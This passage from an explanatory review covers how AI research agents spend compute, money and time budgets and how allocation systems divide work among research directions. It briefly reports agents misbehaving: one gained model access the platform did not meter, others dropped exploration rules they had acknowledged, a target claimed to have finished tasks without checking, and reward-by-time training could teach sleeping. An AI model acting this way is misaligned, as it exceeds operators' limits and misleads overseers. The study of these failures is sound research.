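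Part of the reason may be that training, which draws on the budget, often did little good. In RSIGym, Meng and colleagues compared a more heavily trained candidate with a lighter or untrained one ten times, using the same harness. The more heavily trained candidate scored lower in eight comparisons and won the other two by a single task. Rewriting the harness helped more often. With the target's weights unchanged, Opus 5's harness changes raised its development score on the command line from 6 to 10 tasks out of 30. DeepSeek's changes raised its SkillsBench score from 0.02 to 0.11.

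Harness work is mostly the agent's own reasoning, which the $500 does not cover, and that probably weakens the link between spending and progress.

### What the restricted tracks did to scores

The restricted tracks used only Opus 5, on software and command-line tasks, with a budget of $500 a run. When Opus 5 could change only the training data, the score rose by 6 of 300 attempts on software and fell by 5 of 267 on the command line, both well within chance. When it could change only the harness, scores rose by 0.17 on software and 0.12 on the command line. In the joint track, it gained 0.33 and 0.16 on the same benchmarks.

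The results suggest that permission to change the harness mattered most, but the gains cannot be subtracted from one another because the runs started from different models. The harness runs started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, while the data and joint runs started from the raw model. Harness changes might achieve more or less on the raw model, so it is unclear how much of the joint gain came from them.

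In another data run, Opus 5 spent nearly all its money within a narrow permission and gained nothing. It had no internet access and could use only the platform and a set of standard software packages, with another copy of Opus 5 as the stronger model for the target to learn from. Over eleven and a half hours, the agent spent $469 collecting about 2,600 worked attempts and training nine versions of the target. The training set grew from 45 examples to 1,691 while the score stayed flat. The agent eventually traced the fault to its data format, which had mixed the target's reasoning into its answers and so taught the target not to reason. The version it submitted scored 0.0787, against 0.1049 for the untrained system. Meng and colleagues conclude that fixed training settings leave an agent little room to improve on what the raw model can already do.

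The earlier experiment with training data suggests that the conclusion doesn't hold everywhere. Meng and colleagues also restricted those agents mostly to the data, yet all four raised the software score from 12 per cent to between 33 and 46 per cent. The agents could adjust some training settings from an approved list, and the target worked in a harness already designed for software repair. The weak result in RSIGym may therefore reflect how tightly the track fixed everything else. Two "data only" permissions can have very different effects on what an agent achieves.

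A harness run that started from a better program achieved more at first. Opus 5 began with a harness from DeepSeek and read its logs to find out why tasks failed. The target was stopping when its output was cut short, claiming to have finished without checking, and shutting down background programs the task needed. After Opus 5 fixed these faults, the command-line score rose from 0.30 to 0.41, and the number of tasks the target solved on all three attempts rose from 15 to 26. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same.

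### How model families used the same allowance

Nobody told the agents in the joint track how to divide their money between training and harness work, or how long to keep going. Over the five benchmarks, the two Claude agents' research sessions totaled 24 and 37 hours, and the three GPT agents' totaled between 9 and 12. The GPT agents started their first training job after a median of 11 minutes, and the others after a median of 29.

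The Claude agents spent more of their time diagnosing failures and revising the harness. Opus 5.5 got the best science score with a target it had barely changed from the raw model. The GPT agents tended to build something workable quickly and stop, and none of their runs ended because of a timeout. On software, Astra built a simple tool loop and a training pipeline and reached 0.36 in 1.67 hours, but Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek all scored above 0.50. The next section considers whether agents in general leave resources unused on open-ended research.

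DeepSeek generated training data cheaply and in large amounts. Its submitted training sets had a median of 472 examples, and the one for mathematics had 4,702. It also diagnosed faulty training. On software, an early version of its target produced malformed tool requests. A later version, trained on 227 worked attempts, followed the tool format better, and the score on development tasks rose from 0.344 to 0.600 under the same harness. The submitted system had the highest software score of the six agents, so training can help when examples can correct the target's fault.

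Some of these differences between families may come from the programs the agents ran in. The Claude and DeepSeek models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek's total time of 39 hours is closer to the Claude agents' than to any GPT agent's, as one would expect if the program affects how long an agent keeps working. The experiment compares whole systems, so it cannot separate the model's effect from the program's.

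An agent's reasoning setting can matter as much as its developer. In the earlier data experiment, Meng and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the software tasks at a high reasoning setting and again at the maximum. At the maximum, it tried one fewer version but built a training set of 149 records instead of 50. It spent $402 instead of $182, and the final score rose from 35 to 52 per cent. The $500 budget covered training and running the target on a platform called Tinker, but not the agent's own reasoning. Raising the reasoning setting still more than doubled what the agent spent from that budget, though this result also rests on one run at each setting.

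### Costs outside the budget

Meng and colleagues excluded one run from all their results because the agent had gained model access that the platform did not meter. A budget limits only metered resources, so an agent can use anything else of value without drawing down its budget.

RSI Arena closes the largest such gap by charging the agents' own reasoning to their $300 of credit, which can run out before the GPU-hours do. Grok 4.7 used up its credit at hour 102, after 4,255 calls, with 698 GPU-hours left. The platform submitted the model Grok had put forward seven hours earlier.

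GPT-6 Astra also used nearly all of its credit, $288, and the two agents trained the two models that people rated highest. But over all ten agents, the rank correlation between credit spent and rating is about 0.32, well within the range expected by chance. Spending is also an uneven measure of how much each agent thought, because the agents' models have different prices per token.

RSI Arena's budget still did not cover the ordinary memory that each GPU job reserves on its host machine. In one 24-hour period, eight agents requested more than 64 GB of memory per GPU in 427 jobs. On one machine, four small jobs from MiniMax M3.1 Flash reserved so much memory that four GPUs sat idle and another agent's job could not start. The agents had a reason to save GPU-hours but not memory, and nothing suggests that they meant to block one another.

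Huang and colleagues then capped memory at 64 GB per GPU, so an agent had to use more GPU-hours to get more memory. One minute after the change, Grok 4.7 switched its test jobs from one GPU with 80 GB to two GPUs with 120 GB.

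## Do research agents plan around limits on time and money?

The agents in RSIGym often stopped with money left, but they had a score to track their progress. Open-ended research has no such score, so an agent has to judge whether its work is good enough and whether more time or money would improve it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with generous limits on time and money, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

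### Two questions, six days and $3,000

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and adjust them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The task in the other was to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model loses accuracy on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

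Two agents, one for each question, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start helper agents. Each agent had $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and open internet access. The deadline was 120 hours, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended by 24 hours, to six days. The papers' authors had helped to set the budgets at a level they considered sufficient for the question. The agents could check their money, GPU credit and the clock at any time, and the logs show that they did so often.

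The authors rejected both results. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU machines, and the authors found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and drew broad conclusions from a few failures. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

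### What the agents did with the allowance

In pilot runs the agents had committed to an approach too soon, so for the main runs Kirgis and colleagues barred an agent from starting to write its paper in the first 48 hours unless a helper agent rated its exploration as sufficient. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, ignored the other two and finished exploring after five hours. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could work.

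Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. This matters to a director as much as the unspent money, because a rule such as "spend the first two days comparing methods" divides a budget between phases of the work. If the rule is only an instruction, the agent can drop it without exceeding any limit.

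The personality agent spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the alarm agent about 40 per cent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. The agents handed in drafts before the original deadline with lists of what they would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues granted the extra day. The personality agent used it for one nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and then finished.

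An agent that stops early may be right to do so. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, and expect that it would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The unspent money therefore looks like a symptom of weak research judgement. The agents had run out of ideas they thought worth paying for, and a larger budget would not have given them more.

### A second model that ran out of money

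Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, under the same limits. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. A few hundred dollars remained for writing, enough for a couple of drafts. The experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, but this agent found and used a real data set, while the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data.

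The contrast in spending partly reflects the set-up. Codex ran inside a loop that sent the agent back to work with a fresh review of its paper unless a budget had run out. Opus 4.8 could end its project with money left, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had to continue until something ran out. The repeat therefore can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have chosen to spend more, but it does show that the agent paced its spending badly when it had to keep going.

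Including two pilots, the study has five runs on two questions with two models. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Neither point affects the spending figures, which come from logs, but five runs are too few to show how common the pattern is.

### Why an agent may misjudge its time

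Kirgis and colleagues think the agents are poorly calibrated about how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from human data, but an agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and it does not seem to recognise this. This is the researchers' interpretation, which they did not test. They also point to the public leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models within a fixed time. According to a note beside its results, the GPT-5.5 agent "was manually prompted to continue" each time it stopped before its time was up.

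A language model also has no sense of duration. It "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). A nine-hour training job may add one line to the text the model reads, while ten minutes of the model's own reasoning may add thousands of words. An agent can learn the time only from a clock or from timestamps in its logs. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had spent on a task they had just finished. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps visible and 5.4 without them, though mostly on short quiz questions.

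The agents in the Kirgis study finished early even though they had a clock and read it. They may have lacked a good estimate of how much work would fit into the remaining hours. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to forecast their own working time on 222 tasks, then measured it in separate runs without a limit. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median times were 13, 10 and 6 minutes respectively. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 per cent of forecasts were too high. An agent that overestimates how long the next experiment will take may stop while there is still time to run it. This fits Kirgis and colleagues' explanation, but most of the tasks took minutes, and the error may be quite different on a project lasting days.

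### Asking an agent to use all its time

A director could ask an agent to work for a full day instead of only allowing it to. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by instructing the agent, in one sentence added to each task, to work for a full period. They ran every task at three lengths, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as much | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request |
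|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |

Fable's working time depended mostly on the task rather than the time requested. On the longest requests it stopped early 89 per cent of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested period. The requested time had more effect on open-ended work such as building programs, where there is always something left to improve. For that work, the fitted trend implies that Fable worked about eight times longer when the request was 16 times longer. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the programs that the models ran in, putting Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, most of the gap in how long the two worked remained. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from the models, at least for requests of up to 80 minutes.

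Astra kept time well but did not always use it for research. Of the 158 Astra runs with records clear enough to classify, the agent re-checked earlier work in 74, and in 14 it ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. Re-checking can be useful, but for all three models, the longest requested length raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. Each agent ran each task once per requested length, so single results are noisy, and only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

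### Running out without noticing

Agents also make the opposite mistake and run out of budget before they finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They replayed each record and, at every step, asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether success had become impossible. On every type of task, every model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time once 60 per cent of the budget was gone, and they recognised failure only in its last fifth.

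An agent can note that money is short and still overspend in the next step. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent with 50 credits that spent 38 on its first request for financial data. It acknowledged that little remained, then ordered another expensive report and went over budget.

*Agent in a Bottle* shows the effects of such mistakes on a longer job. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents a file of several million items to label, with 5 million tokens and ten hours to do it. Labelling each item with the agent's own model would have used far too many tokens, so the agents needed a more economical method, such as training a small model. They could check their balance at any time, and their instructions warned that the run would end when it reached zero. In 21 of 60 runs the tokens ran out first, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered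 the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that made thousands of calls charged to that budget, and soon ran out of tokens.

### Showing the balance and warning the agent

The simplest remedy is to show the agent its remaining budget instead of waiting for it to check. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a message, updated after every tool call, that shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. The message begins with a short guide to how freely the agent should use its tools at different levels of remaining budget. They compared agents with and without the message on three sets of research questions, using three models and a limit of 100 calls per tool. Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

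They also varied the allowance for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require searching the web.

| Calls allowed per tool | Balance shown | Searches per question | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | no | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | no | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

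Raising the budget from 10 to 30 calls made the agent search more, so the 10-call limit had restricted it on at least some questions. Raising it from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. It is hard to attribute the gain in accuracy at 100 calls to so little extra searching, and the result varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. When shown its remaining budget, the agent did as well with 10 calls as it had with 100 calls without that information.

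Agents also seem to need to be shown how much clock time they have left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested agents that negotiated with one another under a deadline. They nearly always closed a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which a model can count in the text. They did worse when the limit was in minutes, but often improved substantially when they could see the time remaining.

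Warning the agent when its budget is nearly spent would address the failures in the labelling experiment, but only if the agent can still act on the warning. A single large script can use up the remaining budget between two messages. The reservations described in the previous section would catch that case earlier, and requiring the agent to submit a usable version early on would also limit the damage.

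Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite message, a prompt telling agents to keep searching when they proposed an answer with calls left. This raised accuracy only up to a point, but agents that could also see how many calls remained kept improving beyond it.

Agents do not always make good use of their budget, even when told how much remains. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, told every agent its remaining allowance as it rebuilt software from documentation and a working copy. They raised the allowance from 400 to 800 and then 1,200 model calls. A GPT-5.5 agent that chose each step directly used only about 18 per cent of the largest allowance, about 216 calls, and its score stayed near 64 per cent throughout. They then had a separate controller, also run by GPT-5.5, list possible next steps, weigh them against the remaining budget and choose among them.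 With the controller, the system used nearly all its calls and its score rose from 64.1 to 71.5 per cent.

The controller's own deliberation also uses calls. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the controller scored 56.6 per cent against 62.7 for the direct agent, and it outscored the direct agent only with larger allowances. Extra money helped these agents when part of the system kept identifying useful work to spend it on.

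### Training agents to estimate and pace

Training can improve an agent's estimates of its budget, though results so far are uneven. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of correct estimates, which raised its accuracy in judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5 to about 90 per cent. Predicting how much more budget it would need was harder. Even after a further stage of reinforcement learning, the true figure fell inside the model's predicted range at most 47 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the model had not first been trained on the examples.

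Even a rough judgement of feasibility can save money. When Lin and colleagues stopped attempts that the model had declared impossible, they saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed attempts, and the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A laboratory could use the saved tokens for another research direction. But the attempts were short, with a limit of a few thousand tokens on the puzzles and searches, and a research project that looks hopeless on its second day may still succeed.

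Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents may learn to control their working time by practicing requested durations during reinforcement learning. Training an agent to use its whole time allowance carries a different risk, because if the reward depends only on elapsed time, the agent earns as much by sleeping until the deadline as by running another experiment.

### Raising an allowance and cutting one

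In the laboratory with 100 units, suppose that A's agents would consider their work finished after using 45 of their 50 units, and B's agents after using 35 of theirs. The director moves 30 units from A to B. A's agents now have only 20 units, so they use 25 fewer than before. B's agents have 80 units but still use 35. Total use falls from 80 units to 55, and B's share rises from 44 to 64 per cent, even though B receives no more research than before. The test of directional control gives 25/30, or 0.83, for A and zero for B, so a director who measured only A would wrongly conclude that she could steer the laboratory well in both directions.

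The Kirgis runs also had money left over. The two Opus 4.8 agents spent between $1,000 and $1,250 each, so a budget of $2,000 or $6,000 would probably have changed little, while one of $500 would have forced different choices. This assumes that the agents did not scale their plans to the budget, as Opus 5 may have done when its budget in RSIGym doubled.

Cutting an allowance changes what agents do more reliably, but the result may not be a smaller version of the same research. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit their token limit, this time without enforcing it. On the task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's mean score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on extracting product details doubled from 0.184 to 0.386, but its score on judging search results rose by only 0.074. Some of the gains may be luck, since runs that went badly tend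 to do better on a second attempt anyway. Even so, the limit had lowered some agents' scores a lot and others' very little. If the director cuts A to 20 units, its agents may finish a smaller study, or they may spend all 20 on preparation and deliver nothing.

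## Who divides the budget among research directions, the human or the agent?

In the laboratory with 100 units, the director has so far divided the budget between A and B herself, and the agents have decided only how to spend each part. Software can also divide the budget, as in RSIGym, where Meng and colleagues let each agent split its own. Some newer systems follow an allocation policy, a rule that decides after each result which direction receives the next unit of resources. A person can follow such a rule too, but the director would have to apply it hundreds of times a month.

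### Why early and late attempts have different value

Every attempt at a research direction uses resources and provides evidence about that direction. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2023) describes the resulting choice for human laboratories. They can exploit by spending on projects they know a lot about, which raises their short-term output, or explore by spending on projects they know little about, which improves their later decisions.

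Suppose that every attempt on A earns 50 points and that nobody has tried B. There is a 40 per cent chance that B earns 80 points on every attempt and a 60 per cent chance that it earns 20, so a first attempt on B earns 44 points on average. With one attempt left, the director should choose A, because she would have no attempts left in which to use what she learned about B. With ten left, she should try B first. She gives up 6 points on average on that attempt, but there is a 40 per cent chance that she learns B is better and gains 30 points on each of the other nine, an expected gain of 108.

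Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) models structural biology laboratories this way. Between 2000 and 2015, the laboratories divided nearly one million trials among more than 300,000 projects, or about three per project.

### AutoResearch follows one line of work

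The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch in March 2026. The human's part is to write a plan in a text file. One agent reads the plan, edits a training program, trains a model for a fixed time and keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* puts the pace at about 100 experiments a night on one GPU.

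In a loop where every attempt starts from the best version so far, the whole budget goes to one line of work, and early choices largely determine later ones. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHALAB*, gave such a loop 50 attempts on each of two tasks. On training a small language model, only three of the 50 improved the score. On forecasting road traffic, the loop's final error was 0.02779, slightly worse than the 0.02686 that the same model reached with a single call. Hogan and colleagues attribute this to the loop's dependence on its starting point, but each method was run only once, so the single call may have been lucky.

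### AlphaLab gives a model a written rule

AlphaLab, which Hogan and colleagues built at the bank Morgan Stanley, keeps several lines of work open. A language model in the role of Strategist proposes experiments and cancels queued ones. Other copies of the model write the code and analyse the results, and an ordinary program runs the queue on four GPUs. A campaign has 50 experiments, takes 12 to 48 hours and costs $150 to $200 in model calls. The Strategist's instructions tie its choices to the number of experiments left:

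| Experiments left | What the instructions ask for |
|---|---|
| More than 20 | Explore freely, with diverse approaches |
| 10 to 20 | Focus on the promising directions found so far |
| 5 to 10 | Only high-confidence refinements of the best results |
| Fewer than 5 | Only experiments with strong evidence that they will beat the best |
| 0 | Stop and summarise |

Two models followed this rule very differently on the traffic task. After about ten experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 settled on one family of forecasting models, which had an error of about 0.0226, compared with 0.0227 for the next best family. It spent almost all of the remaining 40 experiments on that family, although its instructions were still to explore freely. It used 14 of the 50 experiments to try correcting forecasts the models had already made, and none of them helped much. GPT-5.2 kept working on several families, and its ten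 best results came from five of them.

Opus searched narrowly and reached a lower final error than GPT-5.2, 0.02142 against 0.02204. But Opus never tried the family that gave GPT-5.2 its best result. Hogan and colleagues mention an error of 0.01837 for a corrected version of that family, well below Opus's, but don't include it in their main results. They count early convergence among the system's main limitations and write that "explicit diversity budgets are needed". Starting parallel agents in different directions is another way to get breadth.

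Like Kirgis and colleagues' instruction to explore for two days, the written rule failed because it relied on a model to apply it. Different models also produced different mixes of research under the same rule, so the director influences the direction of research when she chooses the model that plans it.

It is uncertain how much AlphaLab gains from dividing its attempts. In five runs of the language-model task from identical starting materials, its best score in each run ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, where lower is better. The single-line loop scored 1.020, the same as AlphaLab's worst run, and its model calls cost about a third as much.

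### PrimeScientist puts the rule in a formula

In *PRIMESCIENTIST*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a formula instead of the language model to divide the budget among research directions. Their system, PrimeScientist, stores research plans in a tree. One agent, the reflector, drafts a first plan from the task description. Another, the executor, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports its findings, which an evaluator scores between 0 and 1. The reflector then reads the results and proposes up to three different plans, which become branches of the first.

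At each step, PrimeScientist follows a tree of plans down to one plan. If the plan is untested, the executor agent carries it out. If it already has a score, the reflector agent writes new plans that develop it. Both agents draw on one budget of 1.5 million tokens per task, so tokens spent on planning new directions are not available for testing them. Yu and colleagues compare seven research systems and find three that adapt their choices to the remaining resources, including AlphaLab. Only PrimeScientist charges all planning and execution to a shared token budget.

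The formula uses two quantities. The branch value Q is the average score of the tested plans in a branch. The share of budget left, r, falls from 1 to 0 as the agents use tokens. The chance that the system picks a tested branch is proportional to

Q^α, with α = min(1/r, 10)

With the full budget left, α is 1 and the chances are proportional to the scores. As the budget shrinks, α grows, and small differences in score turn into large differences in the chance of selection. The cap of 10 applies once a tenth of the budget remains. Suppose the laboratory used this rule and A's branch had a value of 0.6 and B's a value of 0.5:

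| Budget left | α | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 50% | 2 | 59% | 41% |
| 25% | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 86% | 14% |

If the two values never changed and every attempt used one unit, A would get about 64 of the 100 units over the month and B about 36. PrimeScientist considers the remaining budget when choosing a plan but does not show it to the executor. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, made their agents more efficient by showing them the remaining budget.

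An untested plan has no score, so the system uses its parent's branch value multiplied by √P, where P is the reflector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how promising the plan is. Suppose the parent's value is 0.6, P is 0.25, and the only alternative is a tested plan with a value of 0.6. The system then uses 0.30 for the new plan. It picks the new plan a third of the time when the budget is full, but only about once in a thousand times when a tenth of the budget is left. A low estimate from the reflector can therefore keep a direction from ever being tested.

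PrimeScientist also removes weak branches. If a new plan scores more than 0.05 below its parent's branch value, the system never selects it again. If the parent's value had been 0.6 when B scored 0.5, the system would have dropped B after that one result, and the percentages above would not apply.

One test task was to explain why separately trained neural networks learn to classify the same images early in training. The system's first plan, to train several networks on altered images and labels, scored 0.689. The reflector then proposed one branch on wrong labels and another on network design. The system developed both, dropped a weak extension of the first, and reached 0.857 in the second by scrambling the structure of the images. It never ran another plan, which was to compare optimisers and batch sizes. AutoResearch reached the same score with 30 attempts, compared with the system's 12.

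### How much the formula helped

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch on three sets of tasks, with equal token budgets. In FIRE-Bench, agents try to rediscover published findings about AI and are scored on how well their conclusions match the originals. In AutoLab, they speed up or shrink programs without breaking them. MLE-Bench consists of past machine-learning competitions. Each system did better on two of the four MLE-Bench tasks.

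| Tasks | Average score, PrimeScientist | Average score, AutoResearch | Average attempts, PrimeScientist | Average attempts, AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, all 12 | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| FIRE-Bench, without the task with the largest gain | 0.753 | 0.727 | 13.5 | 27.1 |
| AutoLab, all 8 | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| AutoLab, without the task with the largest gain | 0.505 | 0.506 | 10.3 | 19.0 |

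On the FIRE-Bench tasks, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3 per cent higher, with 50.6 per cent fewer attempts. Without one of those tasks, the lead falls to 3.7 per cent. On AutoLab, a single task accounts for the entire lead. These figures come from one run per system and task with GPT-5. When Yu and colleagues ran six of the AutoLab tasks three times each with the smaller GPT-5-mini, both systems averaged 0.436.

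The reduction in attempts is more consistent, appearing on 23 of the 24 tasks. It follows partly from the design, because planning took 38 per cent of tokens in a breakdown of their use, which left fewer for experiments. PrimeScientist did about as well with fewer tests, which is useful if the tests are expensive, but Yu and colleagues did not match or count GPU time. AutoResearch reached its cap of 30 attempts on four of the FIRE-Bench tasks and may have had tokens left.

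Planning helps less when the budget is small. One round of new plans uses 100,000 to 300,000 tokens. With 500,000 tokens in total, PrimeScientist scored below AutoResearch on all three tasks that Yu and colleagues tested. With a million, it scored higher on two of them. A director who splits the budget into many small parts may leave too few tokens in each to consider alternatives.

To isolate the formula's effect, Yu and colleagues kept the tree and both agents and changed only how the system selects plans. On eight tasks, with one run each, the formula averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always taking the best branch, 0.551 for UCT (a standard tree-search rule that adds a bonus for rarely visited branches) and 0.546 for random choice. In a second comparison with GPT-5-mini on six tasks, with two or three runs each, the formula averaged 0.537 and random choice 0.502. That difference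 comes entirely from one task, a program for storing data. On the other five, both averaged 0.528. A fixed exponent of 3 did worse than both random choice and a fixed exponent of 10, which is odd if the exponent matters much.

The evidence that adapting to the remaining budget helps is therefore weak. Choosing randomly among the same plans worked almost as well, so the quality of the plans probably matters more than how the system divides attempts among them. The reflector writes those plans, so an agent still strongly influences the direction of research even when a formula divides the attempts.

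### What the human still decides

When software divides the money, the human still sets the total, which affects the mix of work as well as the amount. PrimeScientist's formula, for example, depends on the share of the budget left. Suppose the laboratory has used 90 of its 100 units and the director adds another 100. The share left rises from 10 to 55 per cent, α falls from 10 to 1.8, and A's chance of selection drops from 86 to 58 per cent. The director meant to fund more work, but the increase also moves the laboratory back towards exploration.

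The director also chooses the task and the scoring measure, and the measure may give her the most control over how the budget is divided. PrimeScientist uses one score to compare plans for one task. The laboratory's two directions have different aims, so somebody has to decide how much progress on B equals a given amount on A. If the director scores B more strictly, so that its 0.5 becomes 0.4, the system picks A 60 per cent of the time at the start and 98 per cent of the time with a tenth of the budget left. If she scores B at 0.6, the split is even throughout. Small changes in scoring become decisive late in the month, and she may not realise that she is allocating resources by making them.

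The human can also lose this means of control. AlphaLab writes its own evaluation program, although a second agent checks it for errors and a third tests it. In an experiment on forecasting exchange rates, the system chose its main measure, the Sharpe ratio, which compares a trading strategy's return with its variability. Its two highest scores rested on only five separate trades per currency, and the system's own reports included a warning against trusting them. In another campaign, the Strategist found that the leaderboard had mixed scores from quick checks and full training runs, which could reverse the ranking. An allocation policy that followed either set of scores would have allocated budget to the wrong experiments.

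A person can also step in during the work, as in AlphaLab, where the operator can watch the queue, suggest experiments and veto proposals. Hogan and colleagues have the impression that a remark such as "stop trying convolution kernels" speeds up the search considerably, but they ran their comparisons without human help and have not measured the effect.

### Guaranteeing a minimum share

None of these three systems lets the human reserve a share of the budget for a direction, but researchers on bandit problems have added such a guarantee to search rules. A standard rule hardly ever returns to options that look bad early on, so *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) schedules some attempts in advance and lets the rule choose the rest. With two options and a minimum of one quarter each, the first attempt in every four goes to one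 option, the third goes to the other, and the rule chooses the second and fourth.

In the laboratory, this schedule would change PrimeScientist's choices as follows, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 as before:

| Budget left | Attempts on A, formula alone | Attempts on A, one quarter reserved for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 52% |
| 50% | 59% | 55% |
| 25% | 67% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 68% |

The guarantee matters most at the end of the month, when B would get almost nothing under the formula alone. Over the whole month, B gets about 43 units instead of 36.

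*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) offers a more flexible version. Each option has a guaranteed fraction of attempts, and a tolerance sets how far it may fall behind. The guarantee holds throughout the run, whichever learning rule chooses the other attempts. If it is enforced only when an option falls behind, a minimum of 25 per cent for B would never take effect in the example, because the formula alone gives B 36 per cent over the month and more than that early on. A minimum of 40 per cent would take effect when about 15 per cent of the budget was left, and B would end the month with 40 units.

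The two versions give the director different amounts of control. With a top-up, raising B's minimum from 10 to 30 units changes nothing, while raising it from 40 to 50 gives B ten more units, so the ratio in the test of directional control is zero in the first case and 1 in the second. With scheduled attempts, moving ten units from the free pool to B's reserve adds about 6.4 units to B's total, because the formula would have given B the other 3.6 anyway. In the second month the director wanted B to have 80 units. No formula that accounts for A's lead would give B that much, so she would have to reserve nearly all 80 and leave the software to choose experiments within B.

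If the scores are right, guaranteeing a quarter of all attempts to an option that scores 0.1 less loses an average of 0.025 per attempt compared with always choosing the better one, for as long as the work continues. Patil and colleagues also calculate the loss beyond what the guarantee itself requires. With a standard learning rule called UCB1, that extra loss stops growing once the run is long enough, so the guarantee need not make the rest of the search much worse. Both calculations assume that the score measures what the director wants. She may want a minimum for B because she doesn't trust B's score, and then the calculated loss is little help in deciding whether the minimum is worth having.

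Minimum shares also have to be possible together. They cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, and an option that is sometimes unavailable may be unable to use its full share. If B's experiments can run only on secure machines that are free half the time, an 80 per cent minimum for B is impossible when agents run one experiment at a time. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019) describes a rule that meets any set of minimum shares in the long run, as long as some way of choosing could exceed every minimum.

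To add a minimum share to PrimeScientist, its designers would have to exempt the protected direction from the rule that removes weak branches. Otherwise one poor result could remove B's last plan, leaving the reserved attempts with nothing to run. They would also have to measure the share in the budgeted resource rather than in attempts. If an attempt on A uses three units and an attempt on B uses one, splitting the attempts equally gives A 75 per cent of the budget.

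### Capping the largest direction

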